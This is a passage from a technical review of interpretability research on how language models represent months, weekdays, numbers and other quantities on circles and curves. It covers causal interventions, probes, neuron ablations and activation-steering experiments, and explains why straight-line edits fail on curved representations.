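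Intervening at too late a layer doesn't explain the failure in Gemma, because Juan and colleagues tried several layers there. They used DAS to learn the subspace that controls the answer, then ranked its directions by how closely they align with the periodic components. In Llama, the 11 best-aligned of 16 directions produced 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the 11 best-aligned of 22 directions produced 23% and the other 11 produced 7%, so the full effect required both halves together.

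Even the 84% in Llama overstates the role of pure phases, because on average only 13% of each selected direction's squared length lies in the Fourier subspace. In Gemma the figure is 2.6%, so Juan and colleagues swap the whole 22-dimensional subspace there. This produces the complete intended answer in 69 to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem is given as text or as an image.

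## Testing which circle the model uses to add months and days

Feucht and colleagues concluded that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 to February. They tested and rejected the explanation that the model rotates around the circle on which it represents the months. If January is at 0 degrees on that circle, August is at 210, and adding a half turn for six months gives 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30, or February. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain that researchers expected the model to work this way because January follows December without any extra step on a circle with twelve positions.

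Both methods give February, so a correct answer can't show which one the model used, but they differ in what the model has to represent along the way. The numbers 2 and 14 are the same point on the month circle but different points on the ordinary-number circles with periods 5 and 10, where they leave different remainders. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the same work, shows how 6 + 8 is calculated on these circles. The remainders are 0 + 0 = 0 for period 2, 1 + 3 = 4 for period 5, and 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4, for period 10.

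### Mistakes after December

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama questions about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. They also gave it 10,000 plain sums such as "6+8=", and it solved 97% of them. The table sorts the cyclic questions by their ordinary sum, counting January and Monday as 1 and midnight as 0. For example, August plus six is 8+6=14, so that question belongs to the second cycle.

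| Task | All questions | Sum in first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65.3% | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 71.4% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 70.8% | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

If Llama added months by rotating around a circle of twelve, "four months after January" and "four months after November" would both be turns of 120 degrees and should be equally easy. Instead, Llama gets every months question right when the sum is no more than 12, and does worse with each further cycle. Larger sums tend to go with larger offsets, which may be harder in themselves. But even with offsets of at most twelve months, judging from the figures, Llama correctly answers only 52 of the 78 questions that run past December, compared with all 66 that don't.

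### The MLP in layer 18

To find where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used DAS to search the last token's activations for the starting value, the offset and the answer. For each task they trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and tested on 512 others. The clearest change comes at the MLP in layer 18, where the best subspaces had these IIA scores:

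| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the three cyclic tasks, a swap just before this MLP can change the starting value or the offset alone. IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points just after the MLP, where a swap can transfer the finished answer. The MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs. Plain sums follow a similar pattern, although swaps separate their inputs less cleanly.

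Patching whole activations shows the order in which the inputs reach the last token. The offset arrives by layer 15. Patching the last token's activation at that layer from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" should change the answer to "Saturday", two days after Thursday, and patches of this kind worked 81% of the time. The starting day seems to arrive in layer 18, where attention copies it to the last token just before the MLP runs.

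Feucht and colleagues then used the circular probe from the earlier weekday experiments to look for circles. At the month's own token, they found one in layer after layer. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, at least four layers after a swap could already transfer the answer. Not finding one earlier is weak evidence by itself, because the probe covers only five principal components and would miss a circle in directions with less variance. PCA alone had also missed the circle of answers in Mistral.

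### Moving a sum into a months question

A stronger test inserts the result of a plain sum into a question about months. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces that DAS had found for addition and for months into a single subspace of up to 24 dimensions. They then copied the contents of this subspace from "6+8=" into a months question. If the model represents the answer as an ordinary number at this point, it should now output "February", whatever the months question was.

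At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers questions with the same sums unaided. The months questions never simply repeated the number from the sum, so the later layers must have converted 14 to a month. (Hours can't provide this check, because their answers are numbers anyway.)

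The result shows that the later layers can convert 14 to February, but not that they normally receive 14 when the model answers a months question. To test this, Feucht and colleagues ran the swap in the other direction, putting the subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model should answer "14" if the months question contains an ordinary sum, and perhaps "2" or "February" if it contains only a position in the year.

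The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Swaps from questions with the same answer led to different numbers if the questions' sums differed. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but swaps from those questions led to 3 and 15 respectively. A twelve-month circle could not represent that difference, because both sums would have the same position on it. DAS had also trained each subspace on swaps within a single task, so it had not optimised for transfer between tasks.

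The same swaps help explain Llama's mistakes when the sum goes past December. On month questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

Counting answers that are 100 too high as successes is generous, but these errors have a plausible explanation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that cyclic questions never require the model to represent the hundreds digit, because the sums are always small. The number circles can't encode that digit either, because their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

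Weekdays fit the hypothesis less well than months do. Swaps from weekday questions into sums gave answers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues adopted that numbering for the reverse swap, but in a later experiment they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They suspect that the model has no single numbering because there is no standard one to learn, but they say they don't understand how it numbers the days. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results makes it easier to fit them to the hypothesis, so the months are better evidence.

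### Setting the phases of the sum

If the model answers a months question by computing an ordinary sum, changing that sum's position on the number circles should change the month it gives. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums only, to predict the sine and cosine of a + b at every period up to 150. The probes worked reliably for the six periods listed above. At layer 18, the same probes also detected circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in the activations for months, weekdays and hours.

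The researchers then used these probes to write a new sum n′ at the last token. For one period T, let h be the activation, and let w and b be the weights and offset of each probe. The current coordinates and radius are

s = w_sin·h + b_sin, c = w_cos·h + b_cos, r = √(s² + c²)

The angle of the new sum is θ = 2πn′/T, and the edit is

new h = h + (αr sin θ − s) w_sin/‖w_sin‖² + (αr cos θ − c) w_cos/‖w_cos‖²

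Their pseudocode divides by the squared length of each probe, which makes that probe return its target. The formula in their main text divides by the length alone, which works only if the probe has length 1. They repeated the edit for each period that mattered in the task and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

With α = 1, the edit turns the point around its circle without changing the radius. Feucht and colleagues needed α = 10. Take "four months after March", where the sum is 7 and the answer is "July", and suppose we want 6, or "June". On the period-10 circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 6 is at 216. For a point at radius 1, the two settings give:

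| | Sine | Cosine | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original point, 7 | −0.95 | −0.31 | |
| Target 6 with α = 1 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0.62 |
| Target 6 with α = 10 | −5.88 | −8.09 | 9.21 |

The larger setting moves the point about 15 times as far, mostly outwards, to a radius ten times the one the model itself produced.

With this strength, the edits worked well on average. When Feucht and colleagues steered all the month questions towards a given sum, most of the probability moved to the matching month, and they saw the same pattern for weekdays, hours and plain sums. The probes had never been trained on a month or a weekday, so they can't have learned to produce those answers. Results varied more on individual questions. For example, steering "seven months after January" succeeded for most targets, but steering "three months after January" largely failed.

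Such a large factor may be needed because the edit has to outweigh other parts of the activation that still represent the old sum, or because the probes are better directions for reading the sum than for writing it. A tenfold radius probably puts the activation far off-manifold. Random damage would not pick out June, so the result is good evidence that later layers respond to these phases. However, it doesn't show that the phases are enough to determine the month when the circles are their normal size. Goodfire describes the steering as proof that the circles are "real computational objects", but a footnote to the same post calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles.

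For weekdays, the researchers set only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. These can't be the whole mechanism, because the sums 3 and 13 have the same position on all three circles but correspond to different days (Wednesday and Saturday, if Monday is 1). The model must get the tens digit from somewhere else. The steering experiment didn't test this, because its weekday targets ran only from 0 to 6.

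### Twenty-eight neurons

DAS and the probes show what the layer-18 MLP produces. To find which neurons produce it, Feucht and colleagues measured what fraction of the length of each neuron's output vector lies inside the answer subspace. They kept the neurons with a fraction above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. This selected 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the MLP. The same threshold selected 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of the hours neurons were among the 28 addition neurons.

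They then set some neurons' activations to zero, left the other layers and the attention heads unchanged, and measured accuracy. The cyclic questions here have offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
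| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution in all four tasks. However, accuracy without them stays well above chance, so other components can also produce some of the correct answers. The set is probably incomplete, because when only these 28 neurons are left, most of the new errors on the addition task come from sums of two large numbers. This suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

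Rewording the questions mostly gave similar results. One exception was a question about when a flight leaves, which Llama answered correctly 39% of the time. Keeping only the 28 neurons reduced this to 20%, and removing them reduced it to 23%, so for that wording the rest of the MLP mattered at least as much as those neurons.

Each of the 28 neurons has a period. A period-5 neuron's activation rises and falls once each time the sum increases by five, and its output vector aligns best with the plane that the probes found for period 5. Neurons with the same period compute the remainder together. For "four hours after 18:00", their outputs add up to a vector that points roughly to the angle of 22 on the circle for that period.

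The neurons may also show how the model performs the step that nobody could observe in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs computes two values from the activation, passes one (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. For example, the gate of one period-5 neuron responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and its other value responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The trigonometric identities for adding angles require products like this, with one factor from each input. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model uses the multiplication to combine the inputs, but they don't show that it follows the identities exactly. For plain sums, both values depend on a mix of the two inputs in all 28 neurons.

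Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers set only those two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if the period-2 circle separates numbers that nearly coincide on circles with longer periods.

### What the weekday circle contributes

Engels and colleagues had written a new day onto the weekday circle and obtained the matching answer. That result is compatible with base-10 addition, because the two experiments edit different tokens at different stages. Writing Friday over Tuesday at the day's own token changes the input to the addition. The model later copies Friday to the last token and adds the offset there, so the answer changes correctly whichever method of addition it uses. The experiment shows that the model can read the day from the circle, but not that it adds by moving around the circle.

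The circle of answers found in Mistral may not show that the model adds angles either. In Llama, such a circle appears after the model has formed the sum, so it may only be how the model represents its finished answer. Nobody has run the cross-task swaps in Mistral to check whether the same is true there.

On this account, Llama has to convert a day or month to a number and later convert the sum back to a day or month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the second conversion works. The first conversion must include a nonlinear step if the number comes from the circle, because some of the 28 neurons depend on whether the month's number is odd or even. Odd and even months alternate around the circle, so no linear map from its plane can separate them. That nonlinear step probably happens at the month's own token, because the month reaches the last token only in layer 18, through attention,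 which copies information linearly, apart from rescaling.

Gupta and colleagues note that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements without any arithmetic, so the model could have a circle of months even if it adds in base 10. They also checked 32,799 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. The preceding words shifted all seven days together but didn't systematically turn them around the circle, and once the researchers subtracted the shift, the days formed seven separate clusters. The model could convert seven such clusters to seven numbers without using the arcs between them.

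*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) likewise treats the shape of a value's representation and the model's use of that shape as separate questions. In Llama, the answers also depend on the token and the layer. The model can use the twelve-month circle as input at the month's token, but the MLP that does the addition at the last token uses circles with other periods.

### Other models and backward steps

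Feucht and colleagues studied one model and three cyclic concepts, and they warn that the mechanism may not generalise. Levy and Geva found one part of it, base-10 digit circles, in Mistral 7B as well as Llama 3 8B, although the two models split numbers into tokens differently. But a model can have these circles without using them to add months. The failed phase edits in Gemma show that even a clear circle for the last digit may not control the answer to a sum.

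Queloz and Beckmann take the shared mechanism as a reason to trust Llama on new addition problems, provided that the model keeps using the mechanism and that the mechanism controls the output. The second condition already fails for many questions about months. For "twenty months after October", the model can correctly compute 30 and still name the wrong month.

All the questions also involve counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't ask "What month is four months before July?" or how many months separate July from September. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) included steps of one or two places, both backwards and forwards, in nine cyclic tasks that ranged from months to musical notes. For each task, they searched one MLP layer for a small set of neurons that could preserve most of the model's performance. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seven tasks qualified, and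 the median pair of tasks shared only 12% of the neurons in their two sets combined.

They then disabled one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, and filled in the activations those neurons had on a prompt from the first task. This restored much more of the lost performance when both prompts called for the same step, such as two places back, than when the steps differed. The difference averaged 65% of the loss across 42 ordered pairs of tasks. The information the activations carried between tasks was therefore specific to the size and direction of the step, even though all the tasks had circular representations.

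The overlap is low compared with the 28 shared neurons in Llama, but the two studies selected neurons differently. A search for a small sufficient set can pick different neurons from a larger group with similar functions. Desai and Pendharkar also didn't test for base-10 periods, and their Llama model yielded only ten usable comparisons, too few for their main analysis, so it is still unknown whether Llama counts backwards with the same decimal circles.

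## Producing graded output changes along magnitude representations

Quantities such as a birth year, a town's population or the number of characters on a line can change by a little or a lot. This allows a more demanding test than editing a month, which can only succeed or fail. In a dose-response test, researchers move an activation by increasing amounts along the direction or curve that represents a quantity, then check whether the quantity in the output changes by corresponding amounts.

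### How to measure the response

In the simplest version, the edit adds αu to the activation, where u is a direction of length 1 and the dose α is the distance moved. Negative doses move the activation in the opposite direction. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the doses with the order of the outputs. It is 1 if every larger dose gives a larger output, however uneven the steps. The slope is the change in output per unit of dose. Researchers also need to know the range of doses before the response saturates (stops changing). They can check for side effects by asking the edited model about a property the edit was not meant to change.

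*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that too small a dose has no meaningful effect and too large a dose degrades the output, so the slope of output against dose is informative only between these extremes. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) measures this slope over the range in which the text stays coherent, judged by its repetitiveness and its probability under the unedited model. Steering along random directions provides a baseline slope. Discarding unusable answers does not fully solve the problem of degraded output, because the averages then describe only the remaining answers. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), the share of usable answers at the highest dose fell to 72% in one experiment and 77% in another.

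### Moving a birth year

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" The questions covered six properties, including birth year, population, elevation and longitude, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They recorded the number the model gave and the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the network.

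To find directions, they used partial least squares (PLS). Unlike PCA, which ignores the answers, PLS picks the directions along which activations vary most closely with them. For activations xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the first direction is

u₁ ∝ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)

and PLS finds each further direction in the same way after removing what the earlier ones capture. Seven directions accounted for 91% of the variance in the birth years the model gave. The fit was nearly as good for most other properties, but for elevation it reached only 43%.

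Heinzerling and Inui then edited the activations for 100 people or places they had not used in the fit. They shifted the activations along one direction at a time, in 80 steps covering the range of the training activations. They made each edit in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name. These edits accumulate, so the total shift may have been larger than the nominal one.

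The table shows some of the model's answers for Popper, who was born in 1902, and for the German town of Zittau. The largest dose used was 1.

| Dose | Popper's birth year, direction 1 | Popper's birth year, direction 5 | Zittau's population, direction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
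| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Direction 1 is the most closely related to the model's answers, but direction 5 moves Popper's birth year more consistently. Along direction 1, the year drops to 1619 at a dose of −0.4 and is back at 1888 by −0.8, yet the rank correlation is still 0.91. For Zittau, the rank correlation is 0.98 even though the first step multiplies the population by 250 and later steps give figures that match the populations of China and the whole world. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that such jumps may come from how the model splits numbers into tokens and from numbers that are frequent in its training text.

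Across the test examples, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so using a single direction causes the same problem as it does for the weekdays. This can't fully explain longitude's low correlation, because population doesn't wrap around and its correlation was only a little higher. Elevation was the hardest property to predict from the activations but one of the easiest to edit.

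### Telling a gradual change from a switch

A high rank correlation doesn't show that the output changed gradually. Suppose a researcher tries 21 evenly spaced doses, and the model answers "1902" at the lowest ten and "1956" at the other eleven. The rank correlation is 0.87, higher than the average for birth years, although the model only switched between two answers.

Averaging over many people can also make switches look gradual. If 100 birth years each jump by 50 years, but at doses spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average rises in an almost straight line even though no individual year takes an intermediate value.

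To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to follow one prompt through small doses and look at the whole output distribution. Halfway between 1902 and 1956, a gradual change puts most of the probability near 1929. A switch gives the two endpoints about half each and leaves almost nothing at 1929. The expected year is 1929 in both cases, so the average can't separate them. (Later experiments apply this kind of check to the mean of a number distribution, and to ages and letters.)

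Along direction 5, the model's answers about Popper pass through 1929, 1957, 1964 and 1968 before reaching 2012, rather than switching between two values. But the answer often stays the same for several doses. The records contain only the model's final answers, so its probabilities may have shifted during these plateaus without changing the answer.

Measuring only the first token of a number can also create false plateaus. Juan and colleagues divided the subspace that controls an answer into a part for the digit the model is about to write and a part for the rest of the number. Changing only the latter, for example from 47 to 43, reduced the average probability of the original second digit from 33% to 6% and raised that of the new one from 6% to 32%. A measure based on the first digit would have missed this change.

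### Side effects on other quantities

Moving along the birth-year directions in Llama 2 13B also changed the death year the model gave, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Across all combinations of properties, Heinzerling and Inui found average correlations of 0.58 for side effects and 0.85 for intended effects. (The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low figures for longitude and population, so the two sets of results may come from different calculations.) In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the averages were much closer together, at 0.53 and 0.65.

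Some of these side effects are reasonable, since someone born 50 years later would probably also die later, and high places tend to have fewer inhabitants. But the directions may also encode a general "larger number", which the model converts to a year, a height or a population depending on the question. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model relies mostly on such a shared scale, while the 13B model combines it with more specific directions.

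*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi et al., 2025) found similar overlap in newer models. A PLS regression trained to predict when a person's career began predicted birth years better than one trained on birth years. This evidence comes from probes, so it helps explain the side effects of edits but doesn't measure them.

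### Edits that change a comparison

If a model represents a person's birth year along a direction, moving the activation along that direction should also affect the model's answers to questions that don't ask for the year. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They moved the activation at the last token of the second name along the first PLS direction and counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed.

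In Llama 3 8B, the edit changed more answers about birth and death years than an edit along a random direction did. The advantage was smaller for latitude, where the model got at most 56% of the comparisons right even without an edit. The effect disappeared about halfway through the network. Results for birth years were similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but Qwen's changed answers are hard to interpret because its accuracy on the comparisons ranged from 4% to 58% depending on the wording.

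The measure counts every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the direction expected from the edit. El-Shangiti and colleagues also didn't explore how the result depends on the dose. Varying the dose would turn the yes-or-no question into a graded test. If one person was born in 1879 and the other in 1902, the answer should change once the edit moves the second birth year back by 23 years. For two people born five years apart, a much smaller dose should be enough.

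In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) varied the dose, or the size of the intervention. Cacioli found the direction by regression on the logarithms of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, then tested four doses on 200 questions, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. In layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, the effect grew with the dose. The probability of an answer moved by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as with random directions. In layer 23, where the distances between number representations best matched a logarithmic scale, the effect did not grow with the dose and was barely larger than with random directions.

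The effect in early layers is small, but it varies with the dose and is specific to the direction. The direction itself is less certain, because a regression with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly in any layer. Cacioli notes that later layers may read magnitude nonlinearly or from several subspaces, which a push along one direction would miss, so the failure there doesn't show that the model ignores magnitude in those layers.

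A model's output can change steadily as an edit gets stronger but still move in the wrong direction. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports edits along a direction that separates numbers by how many digits they have. The strongest edit raised the model's confidence in telling two numbers apart by 0.621 in layer 5 of Llama 3 8B but lowered it by 0.242 in layer 8. In both layers, confidence changed monotonically with edit strength.

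### Choosing the value instead of the dose

With a fitted readout, researchers can choose a target value and calculate the dose from it. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) did this for verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in sentences like "I gave a book to her" instead of "I gave her a book". Bias runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the verb always takes the form with "to".

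They prompted Llama-2-13B with several sentences that used the same verb and word order, averaged the resulting activations at the verb, and added this steering vector to the verb's activation in a new sentence. The model then favoured the word order from the earlier sentences. A regression predicted each verb's bias from the steering vector's principal components, rescaled to have equal variance. If z is the list of components, β the regression weights, η the current prediction and η* the desired one, the smallest change that reaches the target is

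Δz = (η* − η)β/‖β‖²

For the bias, η is on a transformed scale that keeps predictions between 0 and 1.

In the unedited vectors, verbs with a stronger bias towards "to" made the model favour "to" more. When the researchers replaced each bias b with 1 − b, this relationship reversed. When they gave all 22 verbs the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs essentially disappeared. This last result is especially useful because any remaining relationship with the original biases would have suggested that the vectors also carried verb bias outside the edited subspace.

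### Changing when the model breaks a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line, a quantity that never appears in the output as a number. The model uses this count to predict where each line ends when it continues text with a fixed line width. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance.

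In one prompt, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. To change the count to c, the researchers replaced the activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation over all tokens with count c. Each value of c gives a different vector to add, so sweeping through the counts follows the curve instead of one fixed direction. The researchers edited three early layers at the last two tokens, keeping the counts at the two tokens six characters apart so that they remained consistent.

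Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A correct response in this task should be close to a switch, because the word fits only if the count is 40 or less. The important question is whether the switch happens at the right count. The switch is unlikely to be perfectly sharp, since probes trained on an early layer recover the count with a typical error of five characters.

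Gurnee and colleagues also removed the character-count subspace, which made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They got similar results later in the computation, where a two-dimensional subspace represents how many characters remain on the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks when a small transformer trained to break lines comes to depend on the count subspace. Removing the subspace has no effect early in training but begins to matter as the curve forms.

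### When a straight direction is good enough

Heinzerling and Inui used straight directions, while Gurnee and colleagues followed a curve. Over a short distance the choice makes little difference, because a curve stays close to its tangent, the straight line that touches it at the starting point. After a distance d, the gap between the two is roughly

d²/2R

where R is the radius of the circle that best matches the bend at that point. Doubling the distance therefore makes the gap about four times as large.

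Take a number circle with a period of 100 and a radius of 1, where adding 1 means turning by 3.6 degrees. Suppose a researcher moves along the tangent by the length of the intended arc, and the model reads the number from the angle of the resulting point:

| Intended change | Change in the angle read by the model | Distance outside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.0 | 0.002 |
| +5 | +4.8 | 0.05 |
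| +10 | +8.9 | 0.18 |
| +25 | +16.0 | 0.86 |

Moving along the tangent works well for changes of up to about 5. For larger changes the response flattens, and no dose along this line can turn the point by 90 degrees, or 25 numbers. A dose-response curve can therefore saturate because of the geometry alone. On the weekday circle, a single step of 51.4 degrees along the tangent leaves the point about a third of a radius outside the circle.

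Uneven spacing causes a separate error, even along a straight line. Suppose a model spaces numbers by their logarithms, and we calculate the size of each step from the spacing at 100. A step meant to add 10 then gives about 110.5 instead of 110, but a step meant to add 100 gives about 272 instead of 200. Cacioli uses the fact that a logarithmic representation is nearly linear over a short range to explain why linear probes can recover numbers from it.

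A straight direction can also work over a long range if the values stay in order when projected onto it. Tiblias and colleagues consider a semicircle as one possible shape for temporal concepts. If 1900 is at (−1, 0), 1950 at (0, 1) and 2000 at (1, 0), with the other years evenly spaced along the arc, the years are still in order from left to right, so the horizontal coordinate alone identifies each one. The character-count curve has a similar property, since a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the curve twists.

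Whether the same direction works for editing depends on how later layers read the curve. Moving 1950 to the right by 1 gives (1, 1), which is well outside the semicircle. If later layers use only the horizontal coordinate, they read this point as 2000, and the edit works. If they use the angle around the centre, they read it as 1975.

Smaller doses can help distinguish these possibilities. Moving right by 0.5 gives about 1967 if the model reads the horizontal coordinate and 1965 if it reads the angle, a difference too small to be conclusive. But the second half of the move adds another 33 years if the model reads the horizontal coordinate, and only 10 if it reads the angle.

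## Why adding a fixed vector leaves a curved manifold

Researchers use straight edits in two ways, and each fails differently on a circle. Linear steering moves an activation along the straight line between two known points on the circle, so the activation reaches the right place but leaves the circle on the way. The other method computes one steering vector and adds it to every activation, which moves most activations to the wrong place.

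### Chords and fixed steps on the weekday circle

On a weekday circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday (0 degrees) to Thursday (154.3 degrees) is a chord. Its midpoint is at 77.1 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the arc is at the same angle, but the chord's midpoint is cos(154.3°/2) = 0.22 from the centre instead of 1.

The radius could still affect the output. Suppose the later layers give each day a logit of 5 times the dot product of the edited point and that day's position. At the middle of the arc, the softmax puts 97% of the probability on Tuesday and Wednesday. At the middle of the chord, every logit is 22% of its value at the middle of the arc, and the two days get only 58%. They tie for first place in both cases, so a researcher who recorded only the top answer would miss the difference.

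The angle also changes unevenly along the chord. It changes most near the centre, so Tuesday is the nearest day for a third of the arc but only 14% of the chord. For opposite months, such as January and July, the chord passes through the centre, which has no angle and is equally far from every month. The angle stays at January's until the centre and then jumps to July's, skipping the months between them.

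The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to any day should give the next day.

| Starting day | New radius | New angle | Angle of the next day | Days moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 51.4° | 51.4° | +1.00 |
| Tuesday | 1.58 | 81.0° | 102.9° | +0.58 |
| Wednesday | 1.86 | 108.8° | 154.3° | +0.12 |
| Thursday | 1.76 | 136.4° | 205.7° | −0.35 |
| Friday | 1.32 | 164.8° | 257.1° | −0.80 |
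| Saturday | 0.63 | 197.9° | 308.6° | −1.15 |
| Sunday | 0.25 | 0.0° | 0.0° | +1.00 |

Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday moves it about a third of a day backwards and far outside the circle. Adding it to Sunday gives a point at Monday's angle but close to the centre. The vector from Thursday to Friday, (0, −0.87), has the same length as the Monday-to-Tuesday vector but points 154.3 degrees away from it. Averaging the differences over all seven starting days doesn't produce a general "next day" vector either, because seven steps lead back to the first day, so the differences add up to zero.

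A rotation by 51.4 degrees moves each day to the next and keeps the radius at 1. For example, it takes Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) to Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The rotation is linear, since it multiplies every point by the same matrix. It works from every starting day because the displacement depends on the starting point, whereas a steering vector produces the same displacement everywhere.

### Steering a predicted distribution

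Sarfati and colleagues measured the effect of moving along a chord in Llama-3.2-1B, using the task from their probing experiments, in which the model predicts the next number in a list drawn from a normal distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 form a curve. With the mean fixed at 500, the activations for different standard deviations form a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. An edit that changes only the mean should therefore move the centre of the predicted distribution and leave its standard deviation at 100.

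Linear steering added part of a fixed vector to activations from lists with a mean of 300. The vector was the average last-layer activation for a mean of 700 minus the average for a mean of 300. When the predicted mean reached 500, the prediction was much wider than it should be. Following a spline through the average activations instead kept the width close to 100. The paper shows these widths in plots but doesn't give numerical values.

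The task itself doesn't force a straight path to widen the prediction. Averaging the two predicted distributions would give two peaks and a standard deviation of about 224, but a straight path in the last layer averages the logits, apart from the effect of the rescaling step before the unembedding. For two exact normal distributions of equal width, averaging the logits gives another normal distribution with the same width and a mean of 500. The widening must therefore come from ways the model departs from this ideal, such as the rescaling or inaccurate logits for numbers far from the mean.

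The model also makes wide predictions without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the prediction widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to its proper width. Linear steering may therefore push the model towards a state that resembles real uncertainty about the mean. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that activations on the weekday circle move towards the centre when two days are equally likely. In both cases, the straight path leaves the fitted curve but may enter another region that the model uses.

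Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison using their probe's weight vectors instead of the average activations. For the straight version, they subtracted the weight vector for 300 from the one for 700, scaled the result to length 1 and added it in growing amounts. The probe does not determine how large these amounts should be. The prediction again lost its intended width. For the curved version, they varied the steering direction with the target mean, using the weighted sums of probe vectors from their spline. This kept the width roughly constant from 300 to about 500, but not from there to 700.

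The curve through the average activations also has limits. If the mean and standard deviation were independent, adding a displacement along each of their curves should predict the activation for any combination of the two. The predicted activations didn't match the real ones, so a path fitted to lists with a standard deviation of 100 may be wrong for lists with a standard deviation of 50.

Comparing linear and manifold steering isolates the effect of the path's shape only if both edits change the same part of the activation. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along curves for weekdays, months and several other concepts. They replaced the whole activation in linear steering but only its first 64 principal components in manifold steering, so their two conditions differ in more than the path's shape.

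### When an unnatural activation misleads

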